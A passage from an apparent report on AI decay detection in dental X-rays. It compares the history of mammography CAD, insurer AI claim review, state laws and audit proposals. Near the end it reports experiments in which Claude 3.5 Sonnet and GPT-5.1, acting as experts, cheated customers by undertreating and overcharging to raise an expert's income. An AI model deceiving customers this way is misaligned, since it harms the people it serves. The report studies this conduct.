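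The important difference between practices is whether the dentist also uses the AI's marks on X-rays to explain why a patient can safely wait. Apple Tree's staff said the marks were particularly useful for showing patients early decay and explaining how to stop it without drilling. A practice that depends on income from fillings and crowns has less reason to use them this way, and a patient who sees only the images that support treatment can't tell what the dentist left out.

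## Computer detection in mammography: an earlier case of approval, payment and review

American radiologists had software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, long before AI reached most dental practices. Like dental AI, this computer-aided detection (CAD) required a clinician to review its marks. Researchers later used cancer registries to check how often radiologists using CAD were right. The financial incentive differed because clinics earned a fee for using the software, not for treating what it found.

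### The evidence for approval in 1998

The FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of California, on June 26, 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before they checked the device's marks on areas that might deserve a second look.

R2's studies suggested that this second look would raise the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in 100 to almost 88, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the agency's advisory panel that the device could also mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than radiologists were identifying. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported that the panel endorsed the device unanimously.

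The machine cost $179,500. Edward Sickles, who led breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

In an early test in a working clinic, Timothy Freer followed 12,860 women screened over a year at a breast centre in Plano, Texas. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reports that CAD led to the detection of 20% more cancers without harming the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests.

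### A fee for using the software

In 2000, Congress decided that Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, should pay $15 extra when a clinic converted a mammogram to digital form and analyzed it with such software (AuntMinnie, *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*). By March 2003, the payment had risen to $19.13, with $3.31 for the radiologist's work and $15.82 for the technical side (AuntMinnie, *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement*, 2003).

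At that rate, the technical payments would cover ImageChecker's 1998 price after about 11,300 mammograms, not counting running costs. By 2007, the cheapest systems cost $50,000, according to California Healthline's *Study*. The payments would cover that price after about 3,200 mammograms. The clinic received the same payment whether or not the software marked anything, and whether or not the radiologist agreed with the marks.

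CAD then spread quickly. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and, by 2008, for 74% of those in the Medicare population. Joshua Fenton, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, said in Health Imaging's *AIM* that its use "skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage", despite doubts about how well it worked in practice.

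The timing suggests the payment helped, but clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography, which made the software easier to use. R2 had already arranged for GE, a large manufacturer of X-ray equipment, to package ImageChecker with its digital machines.

### More recalls and biopsies, but hardly any more cancers

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 screening mammograms in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The mammograms came from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during that time. The researchers used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

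| Per 1,000 mammograms at the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls for further tests | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, both statistically significant changes. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this increase could have been due to chance. For every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists recalled about 31 more women and doctors performed about 3 more biopsies, while the number of cancers found barely changed.

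The kind of cancer detected may have changed. The share that was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37%, a barely statistically significant increase. One likely reason is that CAD was good at marking the specks of calcium that often accompany this condition. Some cases would never become dangerous, so finding more of them could save lives or add to overdiagnosis, much as finding more enamel lesions could prevent fillings or lead to needless ones.

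Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in sensitivity. The evidence of more false alarms is stronger. Specificity was still significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, and it did not recover after the first three months of use. But the facilities chose whether to adopt CAD, and something else may have changed at the same time.

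The American College of Radiology replied that newer versions might perform better. It also objected that the study could not show how many of the detected cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD (ACR, 2007). Robyn Birdwell, a breast radiologist in Boston, accepted that the software led to more recalls. "If you want to find more, you have to do more," she told an FDA panel in 2008, according to Medical Device Daily. This defence is reasonable if the extra recalls find more cancers, but the results from the seven facilities did not clearly show that they did.

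### A larger study of digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the results had improved once radiologists had more experience and digital images. They analyzed 625,625 digital screening mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used CAD for about four fifths of the mammograms.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
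| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, radiologists who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

CAD did not significantly improve any of these results, and leaving out each radiologist's first year of using it made no difference. Radiologists again found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it.

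The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without provide a better comparison, because differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the result. They missed significantly more cancers with the software. Lehman and colleagues still advise caution, because the finding comes from a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD more often for women whose mammograms were hard to read.

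Unlike in the earlier study, CAD did not increase false positives. The programs may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD helped radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women, it would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists using CAD recalled only about 87 women per 1,000, so they must have dismissed nearly all the false marks.

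The dentists in Overjet's 2022 test seem to have been much less sceptical, but most of the marks they saw were correct, so they had more reason to believe each one. When nearly all of a program's marks are wrong, its users learn to reject them, including the rare one that shows a cancer they have missed.

### Why the early tests looked better than practice

Some early laboratory studies measured only whether the program marked cancers on selected mammograms. Radiologists still had to notice each correct mark among the false ones and decide to act on it. A mark is also much more likely to be right in a test set with many cancers than in ordinary screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer. Dental reader studies have a milder form of this problem, because decay is far more common than breast cancer.

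Freer's study was different because it took place in a real clinic. The radiologist recorded a result without CAD and then immediately recorded another with it. This design is good for counting the extra cancers that radiologists find with the marks, but poor for counting those they overlook because they rely on the marks, since each radiologist has to complete a full reading first. In a busy clinic, a radiologist who expects help from the software may do the first reading less carefully.

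A reader study described by Patient Care shows how such reliance can cancel the benefit. Radiologists detected cancers that the software had marked about as often with CAD (83.1%) as without it (82.7%), but they detected cancers it had left unmarked less often with CAD (30.1%) than without (37.4%). Overall, CAD slightly reduced the share of cancers they found. Reader studies can therefore reveal this problem if researchers report results for unmarked disease separately, but few of the dental studies do.

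CAD did better in England. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using the software with two readers in a trial of 31,057 women. The two methods detected virtually the same proportion of cancers, which suggests that the older software could do some of a second radiologist's work when clinics used it for that purpose. American radiologists usually read alone, so for them CAD was an addition to a single reading.

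### How the separate payment ended

By 2015, American insurers were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD, according to Lehman and colleagues. At the time, Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. In a commentary on their study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering CAD, as The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports.

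The separate billing codes ended in 2017 because CAD had become common, even though the largest American study had found no benefit. AMA CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), the American Medical Association's guide to billing codes, explains that clinics now typically used CAD with mammography, so the association combined the two in a single code. The separate fee had helped make CAD common.

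The FDA's 2020 decision to move dental decay detectors to a lower risk class also covered these mammography programs. The agency's rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires companies to show that a device "improves reader performance". The FDA cited a lack of problem reports, but this is less reassuring in light of the study Lehman and colleagues published five years before the decision. They could detect a lack of benefit because they had hundreds of thousands of mammograms linked to cancer registries, whereas a radiologist who misses one cancer can't know whether the software contributed.

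### The Swedish trial of modern AI

The best evidence on newer software comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

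The AI program, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their reading. They could send difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

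| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI, made almost the same number of false positives, and did 44% fewer readings. The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, and the counts of interval cancers, those found between screenings, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers include those that radiologists missed and those that grew quickly after a clear mammogram. They were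 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not make them much more common, and it was large enough to show this.

The researchers told the radiologists to recall any woman whose mammogram was among the roughly 1% that the program scored highest, unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision and reject inaccurate findings to keep false positives low. This is some of the strongest evidence from any field that clinicians can filter out an AI's false alarms and still benefit from its correct findings.

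The trial does not show how many of the additional detections benefited patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next round or later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, which is evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Results from later screening rounds could show whether the early detections prevented advanced cancers.

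Studies in other countries also favour modern AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing recalls. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Biopsies also found cancer more often with AI, 64.5% of the time compared with 59.2%. The benefit therefore does not seem to depend on Swedish conditions, though neither study randomly assigned women as MASAI did.

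### Why Sweden and the United States can't be compared directly

Better software alone might explain most of why AI succeeded in Sweden after CAD failed in America, since about two decades of progress separate ImageChecker from Transpara. American clinics were paid to use CAD and Swedish clinics were not paid to use AI, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that payment caused the different results.

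The reading procedures differed too. The Swedish radiologists knew each woman's risk score, which may have made them more careful with high-risk mammograms and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues intended this effect. Because the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, it can't show how much the marks contributed.

Even without AI, Swedish radiologists also recalled far fewer women, 1.9% in the trial compared with 10.1% at the seven American facilities before CAD. Most of the Swedish readers were very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. At the American facilities that adopted CAD, radiologists who read more than 2,000 a year handled only about half of the mammograms.

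Finally, MASAI was a randomized trial, while both large American studies compared clinics or radiologists that had not been randomly assigned to CAD. None of these studies varied how radiologists were paid, so their results can't separate the effect of payment from the effects of other differences.

### Paid to use the software or paid to treat

The American fee for CAD gave clinics a reason to buy the software and use it on every mammogram, but no direct reason to accept its marks, because clinics received the fee whatever the radiologist decided. Such a fee adds nothing to *f*, which in the earlier rule for when a dentist drills is the weight of the income that depends on treating the tooth.

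Radiologists also don't usually operate on women with cancer or give them drugs, but their clinics may earn money from the tests that follow a recall. In the study by Fenton and colleagues, six of the seven facilities that adopted CAD offered procedures such as needle biopsies. The researchers did not examine whether this income influenced recalls, so it remains a possible reason for the increase, along with deference to the software and fear of missing a cancer.

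Dental practices receive no separate fee for using the software, so they have to recover its cost in some other way, such as by doing more fillings, whereas an American mammography clinic could recover the cost of CAD without finding more disease. Paying dentists a small fee for each AI reading would weaken the link between the software's cost and the treatment they sell, but the history of CAD suggests that it could also lead more practices to adopt software that doesn't benefit patients.

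The rise in false positives at the American facilities is still relevant to dentistry because it happened without a fee for treating the findings. A rise in false positives at a dental practice that adopts AI would not by itself show that the dentists are acting out of greed. Measuring the effect of treatment fees requires comparing dentists who are paid in different ways, as the Scottish study of X-rays did.

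### What a biopsy can settle

After a suspicious mammogram, doctors normally take more images and, if the suspicion remains, remove a small sample of tissue in a needle biopsy. A pathologist examines the sample before anyone decides on surgery. A false alarm can cause weeks of anxiety and an unnecessary biopsy, but the biopsy usually reveals the error before the woman receives cancer treatment.

Dentists can separate two back teeth slightly to look at the surface of a suspected lesion, but they have no comparable way to examine the tissue inside before treatment.

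Radiologists also learn from biopsy results which marks to trust. Cancer detection rose by 20% with AI among the first 80,000 women in MASAI and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become more confident in the AI as they learned what happened to the women they had recalled. Dentists have no such routine feedback on whether a filling was needed.

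Even a biopsy can't identify overdiagnosis in an individual patient. A pathologist can confirm that a woman has ductal carcinoma in situ but can't be certain whether it would ever have harmed her. Researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis by following large groups of women for years.

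## Checks by people who do not profit from the finding

No pathologist examines the tissue that a dentist drills out of a tooth, but an insurer may look at the X-ray before paying for the filling. Insurers save money when dentists do less, so they have good reason to question findings that dentists paid by the procedure profit from. For the same reason, they may refuse to pay for treatment that patients need.

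### How insurers check claims with AI

To get paid, the dentist sends the insurer a claim with a procedure code and often an X-ray. Pearl's *Artificial intelligence set to fix dental insurance* says a large insurer may receive about 40 million claims a year and cites estimates that staff review only 3–5% of them by hand, which would leave 38 million or more that no person checks.

With AI, an insurer can check every X-ray it receives. Pearl's software looks for disease in the image and compares its findings with the billed procedure, according to Dental Products Report's *Pearl granted patent for AI-powered claims processing tech*. The software approves the claim if the findings support a treatment the insurer covers. Overjet checks claims for more than 350 procedure codes against the insurer's own rules on what is medically necessary. For a porcelain crown, Overjet (2025) says a dentist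 should provide evidence of extensive decay, a fracture or an earlier root canal.

Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform* describes how the software approves claims that meet the rules, while dental consultants review others with the help of AI marks. These consultants may also defer to the software too readily, and they work for a company that saves money when they reject a claim.

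Both vendors also sell to dentists. In *DENTAL AI FOR INSURERS*, Overjet promises claim decisions five times faster and quotes an insurer's dental director, who says the software reduced variation among reviewers. It tells dentists that practices using its software had up to 21% fewer claims denied. Both statements can be true if dentists send better evidence, but neither shows whether the treatment was necessary. Overjet also says it is licensed to review claims nationally, so insurers can hand over the whole review process. One company's software could therefore mark a tooth, help the dentist prepare the claim and recommend that the insurer pay it.

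Two copies of the same program make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 tooth surfaces, the program marked decay correctly on 88 and falsely on 81. Suppose the dentist fills all 169, and the insurer pays whenever its own program marks decay.

| Insurer's program | Claims paid for decayed surfaces (of 88) | Claims paid for sound surfaces (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Same program, same setting | 88 | 81 |
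| Same program, higher threshold | 70 | 27 |
| Different program, equally accurate, unrelated errors | 77 | 7 |

A stricter setting of the same program stops 54 false claims but also 18 claims for real decay. A program with unrelated errors stops more false claims and fewer claims for real decay. In practice the errors would overlap, since the same shadow can cause errors in both programs, but an insurer would still gain from using different software from the dentist's. None of these checks would catch a dentist who drills a real enamel lesion unless the insurer's rules also required the decay to reach a certain depth.

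The published figures come from vendors and are mostly about speed, so the effect on denials and on patients is unclear. According to The Dental Billing Podcast's *Are You Giving Insurers Permission to Deny Your Claims?*, about 70% of dental claims now go through AI systems that reject images with technical faults, such as a missing root tip, but the episode description gives no source for that number. If it is roughly right, some denials reflect image quality rather than the patient's need. Overjet, by contrast, says its software can typically handle low-quality images.

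### Why an insurer does not balance a dentist

Under the earlier rule for when to drill, opposite financial incentives move the threshold in opposite directions. With the same values as before, a dentist with no interest in the fee would fill a tooth when the probability of decay is above 37.5%, and one who gives the fee a weight of 30 would do so above about 19%. An insurer that gives the same weight to the money it saves would pay only above about 56%.

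If the patient can't afford the filling without insurance, the dentist and the insurer must both agree to it, so the insurer's higher threshold of 56% applies. This prevents many needless fillings, but it also blocks those with a 37.5–56% chance of being needed, which would on balance have helped the patient. If the patient can pay, the dentist may still apply their own lower threshold and do the filling after the insurer refuses.

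An insurer sees only what dentists bill, so it can't correct a dentist who misses decay because the software didn't mark it. It also has no reason to look at treatment that patients pay for themselves. Unlike any single dentist, though, it holds claims from thousands of practices and can notice one that fills far more teeth than its neighbours.

Insurers have reasons to approve some doubtful claims. A small cavity left untreated may later need a root canal that they have to cover, and employers may drop a plan that angers their staff. But if the patient has changed insurers by the time the tooth gets worse, the company that refused the filling doesn't pay for the later treatment.

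Dentists object strongly to this kind of review. In the discussion that Dentaltown summarized, they feared that insurers would deny claims whenever the AI disagreed with the dentist. They asked who sets the thresholds, who audits the systems and what happens when an insurer's program contradicts the dentist's own program. These questions are fair, since a dentist may have seen a cavity in the mouth that doesn't show on the X-ray, but they apply equally to the software that dentists use to propose treatment.

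### State laws on AI in insurance decisions

American legislators have responded mainly to the fear that insurers will use AI to deny claims automatically. ADA News' *37 dental insurance reform laws passed in 2025* (2025) reports that 20 states introduced bills on AI in claim decisions that year, and at least Arizona and Maryland passed such bills. In Arizona, a health care provider must independently review a claim before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

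California acted earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. The law applies to specialized health plans, and an earlier draft named plans covering dental services. In Arkansas, only a dentist licensed in the United States may deny a dental claim as medically unnecessary, under a rule reproduced in PocketLaw's *Denials of dental claims*.

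Indiana's 2026 law restricts downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper procedure than the one the dentist billed. An insurer may not use automation alone to downcode a claim for lack of medical necessity; a person must first review the patient's record, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*. The bill originally covered only medicine. The Indiana Dental Association asked for dentistry to be included, according to ADA News' *State dental insurance reforms continue momentum in 2026 legislative sessions* (2026).

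These laws protect patients from wrongful denials by requiring a person to review the case before the insurer refuses a filling, but they generally do not require this before it pays for one. The Colorado General Assembly explicitly allows AI to help with expedited approvals. Treating denials and approvals differently is reasonable because a wrongful denial can leave a patient in pain and faster approvals save everyone time. But if the dentist and the insurer use similar software, a false mark on an X-ray can lead to payment, and only the dentist, who earns the fee, is in a position to stop it.

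Many patients fall outside these laws. Large employers often pay for their staff's dental care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law governs such plans, and insurers argue that it overrides many state rules. The California Dental Association says 40% of Californians are in federally regulated plans.

Some new laws could at least produce better evidence. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics from January 2027, and that Washington requires annual reports on AI-assisted denials. If the laws cover dental plans, researchers could check vendors' assertions against these figures.

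### Whether the laws reach the dentist's own software

The insurance laws apply to the company that decides whether to pay, so California's ban on claim denials by software does not restrict a dentist who uses AI to recommend a filling.

Texas regulates clinicians directly through *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025. The law applies to anyone licensed to provide health care in the state, which is broad enough to include dentists. Practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. An agency may discipline a practitioner who breaks the law three or more times, and courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one.

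The Texas law does not specify how to tell patients about AI use, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. A sentence on an intake form might be enough. The law does not address fees or overtreatment, and a dentist who looks at a false AI mark, accepts it and drills has done the required review. A second Texas disclosure law followed in 2026, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. The AMA's *State legislative update* also lists Utah among the states with laws on AI in clinical care.

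A California law, SB 351, prohibits private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with dentists' professional judgement, according to *New Laws 2026*, a guide to the state's legislation. This could cover a manager who demands to know why a dentist didn't treat an area marked by AI, as Joanna Stern's sources described. But the law would not help in a chain without such investors, and dentists might have to risk their jobs to report the pressure.

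### Recording the dentist's reading before the AI's

A simple change to the software would hide its marks until the dentist has entered a reading of the plain X-ray, and save both that reading and any later changes. Pearl's Second Opinion already shows its marks only after the dentist has read the image, but saving the first reading would also let someone else check how the marks affected the dentist.

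That record could help distinguish deference to the software from the profit motive. Both lead a dentist to add surfaces the software marked, but a dentist who defers to it will also drop findings where it made no mark. An auditor with only the final treatment plan could not see this difference.

The record would also show whether a dentist who tells a patient that the AI agrees had found the lesion independently.

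The main drawback is the time it takes, perhaps a minute or two per patient, for which the dentist earns no extra fee. Dentists in a hurry might enter nothing and wait for the marks. Those who want to fill more teeth could list every faint shadow in the first reading, so that no later filling appears to come from the software. The evidence from trials is also mixed. In the Berlin trial, dentists looked at the plain X-ray first and still chose more drilling with AI, but they did not have to commit to a reading before seeing the marks.

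### Showing depth and uncertainty

The Berlin and Amsterdam researchers proposed that a mark show how deep the decay appears to be and how sure the program is. Depth is useful because decay confined to the enamel rarely needs a filling. A patient who saw the words "enamel only" could ask why the dentist wanted to drill.

Vendors would have to test their programs' depth estimates as carefully as their detection. Confusing a lesion in the inner enamel with one in the outer dentin could change the decision from monitoring to filling, or the reverse. Even when the depth estimate is correct, the dentist still has discretion over lesions in the outer dentin, on which professional advice is divided.

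Uncertainty is harder to display accurately, because a mark is less likely to be correct in a healthier group of patients. A program that learned its probabilities from patients with a lot of decay would overstate the risk in patients with little. Vendors would need to adjust the probabilities for each practice's patients, or at least warn dentists when those patients differ from the ones the program was tested on.

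These displays would help a dentist who drills because a solid red outline looks certain, but would do less to restrain one who wants the fee and can defend almost any filling in the outer dentin.

### Disclosing and fixing the setting

A practice that can switch its program to a more sensitive mode can show patients more findings. The Amsterdam and Munich trials suggest that such settings also influence what dentists themselves report. Vendors could lock the setting, or print it on every marked image along with the expected number of false marks for a patient with no decay.

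Some dentists in the Dentaltown discussion asked for settings that each user could calibrate. A clinic whose patients have a lot of untreated decay may reasonably accept more false alarms than one with healthy patients. A workable compromise would be to let practices change the setting but keep a log of when and why they did so. An auditor could then see whether a practice had raised the sensitivity just before a sales drive.

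Insurers should disclose their settings too, since a dentist can't sensibly dispute a denial without knowing how much evidence the insurer's program requires. But practices could then learn which images are most likely to pass. Vendors may also resist a permanent setting, because they regularly update their programs and the same threshold can produce different results in a new version.

### Rereading a random sample of treated teeth

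The blinded rereading suggested earlier for studying dental AI could also serve as a routine audit. Independent dentists would examine X-rays taken before treatment and judge whether each tooth needed a filling, without knowing which practice had sent the images or which teeth it had filled.

Having independent readers reread the X-rays is the closest dental equivalent to sending tissue to a pathologist, but it is far less reliable for a single tooth. The rereaders have only the image, while the treating dentist may have seen a crack or felt a hole. Rereading works better for finding patterns across a practice's fillings. Suppose rereaders reject 80% of needless fillings and wrongly reject 15% of needed ones. The table compares a practice where 10% of fillings are needless with one where 30% are.

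| Fillings reread | Rejected, practice with 10% needless | Rejected, practice with 30% needless |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 (5–16) | 17 (11–24) |
| 200 | 43 (32–54) | 69 (56–82) |

*Invented example. The ranges show where the result would fall about 95% of the time.*

An auditor could usually tell the two practices apart with 200 fillings, but with 50, chance alone could make them look the same. A small practice might need several years to supply 200. Several readers should judge each image, because dentists disagree so much about X-rays.

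Penalizing dentists for individual fillings would be a mistake. If an auditor rereads the X-rays for 5% of fillings and catches 80% of the needless ones among them, a dentist has a 4% chance of being caught for each needless filling. The penalty would then have to be 25 times the gain from a filling to remove the temptation. But if the auditor wrongly flags 15% of the needed fillings in the sample, the penalty would fall on 0.75% of all needed fillings, costing honest dentists an average of almost a fifth of their gain on each one, and some would respond by leaving real decay untreated.

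Someone also has to choose the sample and pay the people who reread the X-rays. Insurers already hold many of the X-rays, but they would benefit from a finding of overdiagnosis. A dental board or a university could do this more credibly, if practices had to supply every X-ray in the random sample.

### A second opinion from a dentist who will not do the work

A second dentist has no financial stake in recommending a filling if the rules bar that dentist from providing it. Otherwise, the second dentist may hope to win a new patient by offering to do the same work or by appearing more honest than the first. In the experiments described earlier, mentioning a second opinion had no significant effect in Zurich, but the chance to buy one reduced overtreatment in a laboratory.

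In the earlier example of 100 AI marks, a dentist who gave the fee a weight of 30 placed 80 fillings. A second dentist with the same information and no interest in the fee would advise against 40 of these, 30 of them needless and 10 needed. The net gain to patients is 800 on the scale used there, or 10 for each of the 80 second opinions. A second opinion is therefore worthwhile only if the money and time it takes count for less than 10, a sixth of the harm of a needless filling. If patients sought one only for the 40 doubtful fillings, the gain per opinion would double.

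Patients usually can't tell which fillings are doubtful, but a dentist or insurer could recommend a second opinion when the AI's mark is faint or the decay is shallow. The second dentist should read the unmarked X-ray before seeing the AI's marks or the first dentist's treatment plan. Otherwise, the second dentist may repeat the same error.

*Doing Less for More* (2025), a theoretical study of patients who search among experts, finds that patients can be worse off as the share of honest experts rises. Patients become more willing to accept the first recommendation, so a dishonest expert has more to gain from cheating. In the model, some experts also offer too much treatment while others offer too little, so a second opinion that calls for less dental work is not necessarily right.

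### Paying by salary or per patient

Evidence from Scotland and Northern Ireland suggests that dentists provide less treatment when they earn a salary or a fixed sum per patient instead of fees. Changing how dentists are paid would not by itself solve the problem of false marks, since the Berlin dentists chose more drilling when they used AI, even though they earned nothing from it. A fixed sum could also leave more decay untreated.

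A more limited change would be to pay dentists more for treating early decay without drilling. If a practice earned something from fluoride and a follow-up visit, it would lose less income by not filling the tooth. In the earlier rule, a follow-up with a weight of 20 would cut the advantage of the filling from 30 to 10 and raise the threshold for drilling from about 19% to 31%. Insurers would pay for some unnecessary fluoride varnish on sound teeth, but those teeth would not lose enamel to drilling.

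### The ADA's planned fact labels

The American Dental Association (ADA) is writing a standard for labels that describe AI programs, somewhat like nutrition labels on food. The ADA Health Policy Institute says the labels would cover a program's intended use, training data, validation methods, performance, limitations and appropriate clinical context.

Such labels could end misleading comparisons like the one between Overjet's specificity and VideaHealth's positive predictive value. They would help most if every vendor reported the same measures for the same images. The ADA's *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* describes an ADA technical report that proposes a way to do this. Someone other than an AI manufacturer would keep a set of dental images with known diagnoses, and anyone could compare programs on it. Vendors would not see the images, so they could not train on them, but the keeper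 would have to replace the images from time to time as results leaked out.

The association also asked the US health department to support independent validation and hold vendors more accountable, according to ADA News' *ADA responds to HHS request for information on AI adoption in dentistry*.

Robert Faiella, a former ADA president, chaired the working group that prepared the technical report, according to ADA News' *ADA technical report calls for external validation of AI algorithms in dentistry*. He is also a former chief dental officer of Overjet, according to ADA News' *There's no hiding from AI*. His past role at a vendor is a reason to want members without ties to any vendor as well, although standards groups need people who know the products, and the proposal would take control of the test images away from vendors.

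The greater weakness is that the label is meant for the dentist who buys the software. A dentist who wants to find more treatment could use an accurate label to pick the most sensitive program. The ADA also represents dentists, who would lose income if they provided less treatment. Patients would learn more from a label that included the change in the number of fillings after practices adopted the program, but vendors would first have to measure this properly.

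### What happened when customers learned an AI's goal

A practice could disclose more than performance. In some of the experimental markets in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), customers learned what goal an AI was pursuing. These were credence goods markets in which the AI set prices and chose treatments, rather than giving advice, and the human expert it acted for kept the earnings.

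Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. An expensive treatment solved both and cost the expert 6 points, while a cheap one solved only the small problem and cost 2. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6. When the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the goal of maximizing the expert's income and no rules limited it, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Most human experts were honest in the same situation, though about 30% intended to cheat at least one customer.

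Erlei then let human experts decide whether to hand their decisions to the AI. In some markets, the AI always maximized the expert's income. In others, the expert could choose the AI's goal, such as maximizing the combined income of expert and customer. Half the customers learned the goal.

| AI's goal | Customers who approached an expert, goal hidden | Goal disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's income | 70% | 56% |
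| Chosen by the expert | 66% | 80% |

*Results with no rules on treatment or prices.*

Disclosing an AI's selfish goal drove customers away, and the AI would have cheated many of them. Among those who had a choice of goals, the share who picked a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11% once they could see its goal, and the share who picked one that maximized combined income rose from 20% to 58%. Total income in the market was then 74% of the highest possible, compared with 52% when the goals were hidden.

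These gains depended on truthful disclosure. The experts did not know that customers might see the goal they had chosen, so they had no reason to pretend. Erlei warns that without enforcement, everyone would claim to have a generous AI and customers would learn nothing.

The result also applies only loosely to dental X-rays. The AI in the experiment always had the correct diagnosis, and it cheated mainly by doing too little. A program that marks decay is not instructed to raise income; if anyone has that goal, it is the practice. The equivalent disclosure would cover how the practice pays its dentists, whether managers set treatment targets, and which setting the software uses. Patients can act on this information only if they can get to another practice.

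A follow-up study, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), had the newer GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers for up to 16 rounds. The AI experts kept trying to cheat unless they were instructed to care about the customer. Letting customers remember how individual experts had treated them often reduced undertreatment and overcharging slightly but increased overtreatment, which matches the earlier argument about dentists' reputations. AI experts instructed to care about equal outcomes also overtreated more.

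Both studies found that markets worked well when experts were liable for leaving a problem unsolved. But that rule allowed experts to give the expensive treatment to a customer who needed only the cheap one. Liability for missed disease would likewise do nothing to stop needless fillings.

### Fraud law and dental boards

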